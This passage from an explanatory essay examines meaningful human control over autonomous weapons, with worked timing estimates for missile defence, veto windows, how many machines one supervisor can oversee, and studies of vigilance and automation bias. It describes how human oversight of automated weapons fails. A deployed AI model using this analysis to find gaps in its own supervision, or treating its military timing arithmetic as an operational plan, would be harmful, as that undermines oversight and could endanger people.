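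- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place of use
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

The third element allows fast weapons. A person must start the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant, but another system may intervene in the person's place, within picoseconds if necessary. An automatic cut-out that stops a ship's gun from firing along a helicopter route would meet this requirement, though it is really another preset limit.

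Roff and Moyes leave open how much of each element is enough, which they regard as partly a political choice. By 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 was describing terms such as "meaningful human control" as "overarching shorthand" that needed more specific rules to give them substance.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

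*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, it would detect whether children were at the target, and would hold fire if their presence gave its users a reason to call off the attack.

These conditionals matter because a system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one experiment, software told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The warship's target profile has a similar weakness, because it tests for speed, height and heading rather than hostility.

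*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This person needn't be at the controls when the weapon fires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

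Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, after too little training, overestimates the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The result is what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls a responsibility gap, in which no moral agent is responsible.

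Neither condition concerns speed, so a weapon that acts in milliseconds could meet both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018, however, that robotic systems of the time would not meet them if they started attacks without supervision in unpredictable surroundings. The conditions also don't ensure that an attack is right. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what she wants, it is under her control and she is to blame.

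### If the supervisor had judged differently

A plainer test is whether the outcome would have changed if the supervisor had judged differently. Suppose a captain switches the ship's gun to automatic at 14:00. At 14:11 it fires at a crewed jet, and the officer on watch first learns of the target when the gun starts firing. The jet is hit before the officer can reach the switch. The engagement fails the test, because a different judgement by the officer would not have changed the outcome. The decision to activate the gun passes, because if the captain had decided at 14:00 that there were too many aircraft nearby and left the gun on manual, it wouldn't have fired by itself.

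On its own, the test is too easy for approval to pass. If an officer in Gaza had refused a name, the proposed strike would presumably not have gone ahead, even if that officer spent only 20 seconds on each one. It is also necessary to ask whether the officer would have judged differently if the target had been a civilian. The two questions combine as follows:

**Chance of stopping a mistake = chance of recognising it × chance that the objection takes effect in time**

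Suppose an officer who must approve every strike recognises only 20% of mistakes. Every refusal takes effect, so the officer stops 20% of them. Another officer, who has a veto, recognises 80% of mistakes but can object in time to only a tenth of those, and so stops 8%. The figures are invented, but they show that control can be nominal under either arrangement, because the first officer misses most mistakes and the second usually can't object in time.

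| Arrangement | Hardest of Roff and Moyes's elements | Tracking and tracing | Would a different judgement change one engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accurate information about the target | Tracking depends on a real examination; tracing needs an approver or commander who understands the system | Yes, a refusal stops it |
| Envelope | Information that stays accurate after activation | The weapon tracks only what its limits test; tracing leads to whoever set them, if they understood the weapon | Not after activation, unless someone can also intervene |
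| Veto | Time to intervene | Tracking depends on what the officer can notice; tracing needs someone who knows how the system fails | Only within the veto window |
| Monitoring | Time to intervene | The weapon may ignore important facts until someone stops it; tracing needs someone who knows the signs of error | Rarely for the first wrong shot, more often for later ones |
| Mission command | Predictability and transparency | The software must respond to the purpose of the order; tracing fails if nobody understands how it interprets orders | Not while it acts alone |

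### Control over the whole operation

Defenders of supervised and preset weapons can accept every "no" in the last column. They reply that control belongs to the operation as a whole, so one missed veto doesn't show that control was absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Roorda's version of this argument. Roorda argues that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will release an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that commanders are responsible if they release it elsewhere.

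This reply is somewhat persuasive. A captain who halves the time a gun spends on automatic can expect fewer mistaken shots, and so influences who gets hurt, even if nobody could have stopped any particular shot.

Critics object that a single human decision would cover too much. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic (IHRC), calls for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Roff and Moyes agree, and worry that if larger and larger operations are counted as one attack, commanders will know less about what their decision covers. But they admit that one attack can include several uses of force against several targets, and that its limits in space and time are unsettled. A 20-minute defence against a missile raid might count as one attack, but a month-long patrol would be much harder to describe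 that way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance, but doubt that current procedures ensure it. Before a weapon is released, a general might have to judge whether it can operate lawfully where it will be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch the weapon off at once. Requiring the general to consider these questions doesn't ensure that the general can answer them.

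The defenders' reply would fail if the decision to activate the weapon were also control in name only. That could happen if the commander couldn't predict roughly what the weapon would do, or if standing orders kept it on automatic whatever the conditions. It could also happen if the operation went on so long that the commander's information no longer described the place, and nobody could renew or withdraw permission. In each case somebody switched the weapon on, but somebody also arms a land mine without controlling whom it hits.

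The reply would also be empty if its defenders treated every mistake as one missed veto and never as evidence about the operation. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand how many mistaken engagements, or how long a delay in halting the gun, would show that control had failed. A navy could then compare its logs with that standard. It should also check whether captains ever kept the gun on manual because the sky was crowded, or tightened its limits after a bad exercise. If captains activated it the same way regardless of what they learned, they had no more real control than an officer whose veto always came too late.

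## Whether there is time for a veto

"Machine speed" covers both a drone that takes minutes to arrive and a missile that crosses its last five kilometres in five seconds. An officer may have plenty of time to veto a shot at the drone and none to veto one at the missile, so the dispute over nominal control is partly about how much time the officer has.

An officer can veto an engagement only if:

**veto window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system delay**

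System delay is the time between pressing the button and the weapon's response. A display that lags by three seconds shortens the window by three seconds, because the officer starts late.

### How long people take

A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to react. A veto takes longer because an officer must first work out what the target is, often after hours in which the machine has made no mistakes.

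The closest well-studied case is a driver taking over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures the time from the car's request for help to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. In one analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, the times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are averages for groups of drivers, so some individuals were slower. The 19.79-second figure is an outlier, as every other value in the data was 8.7 seconds or less, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021).

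Takeover times depend a good deal on circumstances. In one experiment, young drivers took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would have needed more than eight seconds. The real share is probably higher, because takeover times tend to have a long tail of slow responses. A veto window that suits the average officer will therefore be too short for many others, and sometimes for that officer too.

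Liang and colleagues report that tight deadlines make people take over quickly but also overreact. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation matter too. Similarly, an officer who hits the stop button within two seconds may have understood the problem or may just have been startled.

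Drivers may mistake a request to take over that comes very early for a false alarm. Similarly, if a weapon announced engagements minutes ahead and then cancelled most of them, its supervisor might learn to ignore the announcements.

These figures apply only roughly to weapons. A driver gets an alarm, already knows how to drive, and can see the road. An officer may get no alarm when the computer reports a wrong answer with high confidence, and may need something that isn't on the screen, such as an answer to a radio call. An automated car can also slow down to give its driver more time, but a ship can't slow an incoming missile. These differences suggest that a veto takes longer than a takeover. On the other hand, a trained officer on watch isn't distracted like a driver who is reading a book. Takeovers in real cars also tended to be quicker than in the wider research, with averages of 0.83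 to 3.10 seconds for four manufacturers.

The driving studies suggest that two or three seconds is about enough time to start responding. An example with two hypothetical officers shows what a full veto might require.

| Part of the veto | Officer already looking at the track | Officer busy with another task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Understand | 5 | 15 |
| Decide | 2 | 3 |
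| Act | 1 | 1 |
| System delay | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **24** |

The first officer is the better case. Whether people stay that alert is a question for the next section.

### A missile over the horizon

A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. This happens at a distance of about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. An antenna at 20 metres can therefore first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away.

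Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The interceptor needs five seconds to get there. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 75 seconds to reach the same point, so the crew must launch within about 70 seconds of first seeing it. If the missile flies at 1,000 metres per second, they have about 18 seconds.

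The radar and computer need some of that time to establish a track and identify it. If they take 15 seconds, 55 seconds remain against the slower missile and three against the faster one. Both invented officers could veto a shot at the slower missile. The busy one could also examine a raid of four in 54 seconds, taking 24 seconds over the first missile and 10 over each of the rest. Neither officer would have time to veto a shot at the faster missile, even if the interceptor can be aborted in flight, which extends the window to about eight seconds.

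Waiting the full 55 seconds would give up the chance to fire again if the first interceptor misses. If the ship launches as soon as it has identified the slower missile, the interceptor meets the missile nearly 18 kilometres out, and the crew has almost 40 seconds to launch another. If the ship first waits 10 seconds for an objection, the meeting point moves about two kilometres closer and the crew has about 30 seconds for the second launch, which a captain might well accept. Against the faster missile, there is no time for a second shot even without a pause.

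Better sensors can add more time for a veto than faster officers can. Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds only about four kilometres of detection range, which gives 14 more seconds against the slower missile and four against the faster one. But a radar on an aircraft at 1,000 metres would detect either missile from nearly 140 kilometres away, giving more than two minutes' warning of even the faster one. The ship would then depend on the aircraft being there and on the link between them.

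The targets a captain would most want to spare may allow more time. A crewed jet flying as low and fast as the slower missile allows no more time than the missile does. But at 50 metres, the same jet would appear about 48 kilometres away, and the ship's crew would have more than two minutes before the last launch, long enough to call it on the radio. The extra time helps the officer only if the system holds fire during the call, so the setting that controls when it shoots can matter as much as the jet's speed.

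### Times from the Red Sea and elsewhere

American destroyers faced missiles at least as fast when they defended shipping against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of the US command for the Middle East, said a destroyer's captain "has about nine to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile travelling at about Mach 5, according to The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*. In the same interview, he put the time from launch to impact at about 75 seconds, according to The Palestine Chronicle.

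Cooper gave these figures in a CBS News television interview, and they aren't measurements. Still, CBS reported that four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, which suggests that 9 to 15 seconds can be enough to decide to fire. A short window is less of a problem when there is little to understand, and this decision may have been easy because very few things in the sky travel at Mach 5 and none of them carries passengers. But the Houthis also mixed ballistic missiles with cruise missiles and drones, so a crew might have to make a harder decision at the same time.

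On land, a mortar bomb fired at 200 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees stays in the air for about 35 seconds, ignoring air resistance. That is much longer than Singer's figure of half a second for the operator of C-RAM, the Army's gun against mortar bombs. Both figures could be right, because the flight time is the most a supervisor could have, and the supervisor gets far less if the screen shows the target only when the gun is almost ready to fire.

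The time available for a veto varies more with drones. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive if sensors detect it five kilometres away, but only 10 seconds if they first detect it at 500 metres, so slow weapons can leave as little time as fast ones.

### How much happens before a halt

Officers who can't veto single engagements may still be able to stop the system. The number of engagements it completes in the meantime is:

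**engagements before a halt = firing rate × halt delay**

A system that completes 12 engagements a minute and takes 20 seconds to stop will complete four more after the first sign of error. At three a minute, it will complete one more. Halving the stopping time reduces this number as much as halving the rate, and may be easier for a ship that needs to fire quickly.

If the first sign of error was one misidentification among many correct ones, the other engagements may be fine, and stopping could do more harm than good. But if a faulty radar setting has put a whole class of civilian aircraft into the target profile, all four could be wrong.

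The formula undercounts when nobody can recall a weapon after launch. If each interceptor flies for 30 seconds and the system launches 12 a minute, about six are in the air at any moment. If an officer takes 20 seconds to stop further launches, ten interceptors will still reach their targets, six already in flight and four launched during the delay.

The firing rate also has to include every weapon that shares the fault. Ten launchers that each fire twice a minute together fire 20 times a minute, so a 20-second delay in halting them lets through six or seven engagements. A shared cap on engagements across all ten launchers would limit the damage however slowly the officer reacts.

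An objection that comes too late to save the people in one aircraft may still be worth recording. The contributor to The Cipher Brief points out that reviewers' corrections can help engineers improve a system.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

One supervisor for each weapon is expensive, and armed forces want one person to handle many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many. They call the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once the *fan-out*:

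**fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) / interaction effort**

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends dealing with one robot. Neglect tolerance is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and then works well alone for 90, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle, is (10 + 90) ÷ 10, which is ten. Olsen and Wood restated the idea in *Fan-out*, using the time a robot stays active and the time a person spends interacting with it.

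The formula has limits, several of which Olsen and Goodrich set out themselves. Adding robots makes each one harder to manage, because the person has to remember what all of them are doing. People who don't trust a robot check it sooner. A task may also have room for only so many robots. Designers can raise neglect tolerance by making a robot slower, but that may not suit the job. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues predicted how teams of robots would perform in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, but only under certain assumptions of independence. Weapons responding to the same raid are unlikely to behave independently.

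Another difficulty with the formula is more serious for weapons. A robot can appear to be progressing well towards its goal while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a weapon that quickly destroys one vehicle after another appears to be working well, even if the vehicles are civilian buses. A supervisor with a veto needs to know how long the weapon can operate before it does something unacceptable, and its apparent performance may not show that.

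Vetoes also have deadlines, which fan-out does not account for. Suppose ten weapons each propose an engagement every 100 seconds on average, and an officer needs 10 seconds to examine each proposal. The formula gives a fan-out of ten, so one officer should just be able to examine them all. But if the proposals arrive at random, and each engagement goes ahead unless the officer starts examining the proposal immediately, about half go ahead unexamined because the officer is busy with another. Even with five weapons, a third of the proposals go unexamined, although the officer is busy only a third of the time.

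Longer windows would let some proposals wait while the officer reviews others. Without them, the officer needs a lot of spare time to review most proposals before their windows close, and a commander who sees an officer idle for two-thirds of a shift will be tempted to assign that officer more weapons.

### One person and a hundred robots

The largest field evidence on supervising many machines comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

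In November 2021, at a mock town on an Army base in Kentucky, two commanders took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground robots. Each wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm. The robots searched buildings for printed tags that represented hostile fighters, bombs, intelligence and civilians. The commanders usually gave a group of robots a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose which robots would go and how. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback calling a play and said nobody could have driven so many vehicles individually.

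Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classed the commander as overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%. The busiest period was a 35-minute demonstration for official visitors, when the commander was told to keep as many vehicles moving as possible and was overloaded in 16.2% of estimates. The longest unbroken overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, soon after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many needed new batteries.

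This detail matters for the veto condition because it means the longest overload came when the commander was trying to understand the swarm. One commander also described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to select each one himself. Vetoing particular engagements is much closer to dealing with robots one at a time, which scaled poorly, than to directing them in groups, which scaled well.

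The result is narrower than the paper's "Yes!" in other ways:

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week.
- The largest totals include simulated vehicles. During the demonstration, the commander deployed 74 real ones.
- The headset couldn't track the commanders' eyes, so the algorithm used a standard value for visual workload, probably a large part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised its estimates of physical workload.
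- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and sometimes told the commander which task to assign next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another arrangement in the same programme, divides the human team into five roles, with separate people to command the swarm, operate it and monitor its health.

The exercise also did not test vetoes over lethal force. A robot could identify a tag by reading it correctly, so the commanders rarely had to ask whether a "hostile" was really a farmer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system more prone to misidentification might increase the workload.

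Communications trouble also delayed the commanders' information. At one point, the positions on the display were at least 30 seconds out of date, and a commander recalled that "we were flying blind". If a supervisor's display lags by 30 seconds, a 20-second veto window will close before the supervisor can see that it has opened.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), a more recent laboratory study, tested how sudden changes in the number of machines affect people's accuracy. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. A change of two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Participants were less accurate after an increase of eight than when the number stayed the same, and more accurate after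 a decrease of eight.

The participants were online volunteers rather than trained operators, and software could easily detect a missing drone. But a raid that grows from eight targets to sixteen is ordinary in air defence, and that is when a supervisor would most need to spot the odd one out. Hunt and colleagues also reject a universal limit on how many machines a person can manage, because the number depends on the task, the interface and how the machines behave. A rule of one officer for every ten weapons would therefore be too strict for some systems and too loose for others.

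### What each form of control costs in time

The next table assumes the slower missile, which leaves 55 seconds after tracking, and an officer who needs 10 seconds for each target. For monitoring, it assumes the system that completes 12 engagements a minute and takes 20 seconds to stop.

| Form of control | Delay added to a correct engagement | Time left to correct a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10 seconds, plus any wait while the officer examines other targets | As long as the officer takes, because the weapon waits |
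| Engagement envelope | None after activation | None, unless someone can also intervene; the limits bound how many wrong ones follow |
| Veto while the weapon waits for the last safe launch | None from the veto itself, but the ship has given up its second shot | Up to 55 seconds |
| Veto with a fixed 10-second pause | 10 seconds | 10 seconds, if the officer is free |
| Monitoring | None | Usually none for the first; four more follow before the halt |
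| Mission command | None while the system acts alone | None until it reports back and someone can reach it |

Against the faster missile, an officer who insisted on approving the shot would launch seven seconds too late, and the interceptor would meet the missile just over a kilometre from the ship. A 10-second pause for a veto would have the same result. Before the raid, the captain can still decide whether to switch the system to automatic, what limits to set on it, and whether to ask for a radar aircraft overhead.

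## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

An officer with enough time to stop a mistaken engagement may still fail to notice the mistake, or may suspect one and let the weapon fire anyway. Psychologists have studied both failures since the 1940s, usually with students or pilots and only occasionally with soldiers. Most of their results apply whether a person must approve each engagement or can veto it, because either way the person has to check a machine that is nearly always right.

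### Watching for something that rarely happens

The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, to study why people on watch became less reliable over time. In his clock test, which he published in 1948, military personnel watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. They still disagree about the cause. Some think a dull task leaves the mind underused, so it wanders, while others think steady watching is hard work and wears people out.

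A 10% decline would mean that a supervisor who catches 80% of errors when fresh catches a little over 70% half an hour later. Slow responses can matter more than missed errors. American researchers later had 48 men monitor 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals to detect every half hour. The men with 4 or 8 targets kept up their speed, but those with 16 slowed down, mostly because they had more very long delays. One long delay is enough for a supervisor to miss a veto window.

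A weapon's supervisor would also encounter errors much less often than ten times in half an hour. If one in 100 proposed engagements is wrong and each watch brings 20 proposals, an officer will encounter an error about once every five watches.

People who only watch also lose track of what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules, and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working through the problem to passively taking in the system's output. How much control people kept made a large difference to their awareness, which is one reason *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores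 intermediate levels of automation.

Pilots show the same effect. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a flight simulator study in which software automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the aircraft's systems. Pilots with this software were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to correct it or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

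Olson, a US Air Force major, explains that pilots of automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments but check only the ones that should change if the system is doing what they expect. They therefore miss changes they had no reason to expect. Similarly, a ship's officer who expects an interceptor to go to track three might confirm that it did and never look at what the computer was doing about track seven.

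### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine too readily, can lead people to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on its bad advice.

The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites as evidence against approval tested the effect of bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked 64 undergraduates to choose which missile to redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. After 90 minutes of training, each student solved two problems on paper, one with icons showing how the computer rated the candidate missiles and one without. For half of the students, the problem that showed the ratings also included intelligence that the computer couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

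The students decided faster with the ratings, with no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. But they did worse when the top recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 40 experiments). They took no longer when it was wrong, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence didn't make them stop and think. The problems with that extra intelligence may have been harder anyway, so the bias could be smaller than the result implies.

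Cummings and Guerlain also report a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who received advice from a computer did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Advice can therefore help overall and still make it harder for people to catch errors in the advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes simulations in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill them, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their minds. To raise the apparent stakes, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too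 Much Trust in AI*, about 70% of participants' first choices were right, but only about 50% of their final choices were, no better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

The participants never learned whether their choices were right, so they couldn't discover how unreliable the robot was. A crew that trained with a system would normally see some of its mistakes. But an officer who approves strikes on distant buildings may get little more feedback than these participants did.

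Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people more often relied on AI too little than too much. It also contrasts judges, who ignored helpful recommendations about bail, with physicians, who changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion. An officer who distrusts a good system will veto sound engagements, which on a warship could be deadlier than trusting the system too much.

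### Cadets and the public

Most of these experiments tested civilians and used software much older than today's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the closest recent test of future officers, compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public.

The results for the public come from a 2022 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which might be partly hidden. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomised whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Automation bias was strongest among people who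 knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more.

In May 2025, the cadets did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's main text gives the share of answers changed as 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its tables give 14% and 23%. By either set of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser as for the one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

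Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust such systems more appropriately, possibly because of their training. A simpler explanation that also fits the figures is that the cadets needed less advice, since they identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds and the civilians only 52%. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. It was sensible of the cadets to put more trust in an adviser described as more thoroughly tested, but this didn't help them find its errors, because the experiment randomised whether the advice was right.

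The experiment is evidence against assuming that soldiers defer to machines as readily as students do, but it doesn't overturn the finding that experts are prone to automation bias. It also used scripted advice labeled "AI" rather than a real system, and people might respond differently to a current system that can give arguments for its answer.

### Approval and veto compared

The earlier example of an officer facing 100 proposed engagements assumed that the officer would catch errors equally well under consent and negation. Two groups of researchers tested similar arrangements with people supervising several simulated drones.

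Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had participants control up to four UAVs. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that the participants were most aware of the situation and performed best under management by consent, compared with manual control and management by exception. But Ruff and other colleagues found no difference in a second study in 2004.

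Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four armed drones attacking air defences. In the veto condition, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could object. In the other three conditions, operators gave the orders to arm and fire, with different amounts of help in planning. Text messages occasionally removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message might let a drone destroy that target.

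Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier of the two sessions. Those with a veto destroyed more than those using either of the two graphical planning aids, even though they did better on questions about what was happening. They apparently had time to follow events but didn't check each shot against the updated list. Cummings and Mitchell suggest automation bias as the cause and advise against management by exception for releasing weapons. However, participants with the least automation also destroyed more wrong targets than those with the planning aids, and the differences between conditions weren't statistically significant. With three people in each condition, one inattentive person could have produced the pattern.

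People can also miss errors when they must approve each action. In Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Each descent included an instruction that conflicted with another goal or that the aircraft's systems carried out wrongly. The pilots had to consent to what the automation proposed, and they often missed the conflict, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. For example, Olson describes aircraft computers that delete stored altitude limits when the pilot selects a different runway. A pilot who checks only that the runway has changed will approve the deletion too.

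These pilots were experienced, and the rule required them to agree before anything happened, yet many approved actions they hadn't understood. Trust explains only part of this. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that pilots who trusted air traffic control more were worse at detecting conflicts, but so were pilots who trusted the automation less. Making supervisors trust a machine less may therefore not help them find its mistakes.

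This evidence does not show that people catch more errors when asked for approval than when given a veto. The clearer difference is that if the person does nothing, the engagement goes ahead under a veto but not under an approval requirement.

### Why supervisors stop vetoing

An officer who has checked 500 correct proposals from a machine has good reason to trust it, and will reasonably check the next one less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

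Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful act, even when the outcome is the same. This attitude favours holding fire when a weapon needs an officer's approval, but it favours letting the weapon fire when the officer has only a veto, because the weapon then fires if the officer does nothing.

Officers need a reason to veto a shot but usually don't need one to stay silent, so the fear of blame that discourages them from overriding a recommendation also discourages them from vetoing. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, describes a related dilemma for air traffic controllers who manage by exception. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for the evidence may leave them too little time to solve the problem.

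When a system rarely errs, most of even a skilled supervisor's vetoes can be mistaken. As an illustration, suppose a system proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are wrong, and the supervisor catches 60% of the errors but wrongly vetoes 5% of the sound proposals. She would correctly veto 6 engagements and wrongly veto about 50.

- Errors stopped: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Sound engagements vetoed: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50
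- Share of vetoes that are right: 6 ÷ 55.5 = 11%, or about one in nine

The supervisor is much more likely to veto a wrong proposal than a sound one, but sound proposals outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. In the next table, the supervisor's skill stays the same and only the system's error rate changes.

| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Errors stopped | Sound engagements vetoed | Share of vetoes that are right |
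|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.6 | about 50 | 1% |

As the system improves, the supervisor's record looks worse. In the middle row, the system alone makes the right choice 99% of the time. When the supervisor can veto, four errors still get through and she blocks about 50 sound engagements, so the outcome is right about 95% of the time. A commander who counts every mistake equally will conclude that the supervisor does more harm than good. After a few debriefings showing that eight out of nine vetoes were wrong, the supervisor may agree and start vetoing only when she is certain. If she then catches only one error in ten, the other nine go through even though she still has the power to veto them.

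Mistakes should be weighted by the harm they do. In the middle row, supervisors veto about eight sound engagements for every error they stop, so vetoing is worthwhile if a mistaken attack does more than eight times as much harm as a missed one. As with the choice between consent and negation, attacks on trucks will usually meet that test and defence against missiles probably won't. A commander who wants officers to keep using the veto would have to tell them in advance how many mistaken vetoes are acceptable, and not punish them for staying within that number.

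### What might help

Evidence that training helps is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that badly designed displays contribute to it even in highly trained users such as pilots. The West Point results are more encouraging, but the cadets were also more skilled at the task, so it is unclear how much their training helped.

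Training may work better if it teaches people how a particular system fails. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested 60 people who worked with an AI system on a simulated surveillance mission. Some first read documentation about the system, some practised with it, and some did neither. The most useful information covered how the system made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Those who practised worked out much of this and experimented more with the controls, but they felt they understood the system's inner workings less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with practice. A weapon supervisor's practice would need to include the system's actual mistakes, since an officer who has seen it confuse a crewed jet with a missile will know when to check its identifications.

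*Displayed uncertainty* could help supervisors judge how far to rely on a system. One of Cummings and Mitchell's displays warned operators of busy periods ahead. Warnings about the next five minutes were highly likely to be right and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less so, but the display didn't show the difference. Under heavy workload, participants treated all the warnings as equally likely and planned badly. This is a reason to show uncertainty, though it doesn't prove that doing so would have solved the problem. The West Point cadets responded to information about an adviser's testing, even though that information didn't indicate whether the advice was right. A confidence figure on a weapon's display would help only if targets marked 99% were correct about 99% of the time.

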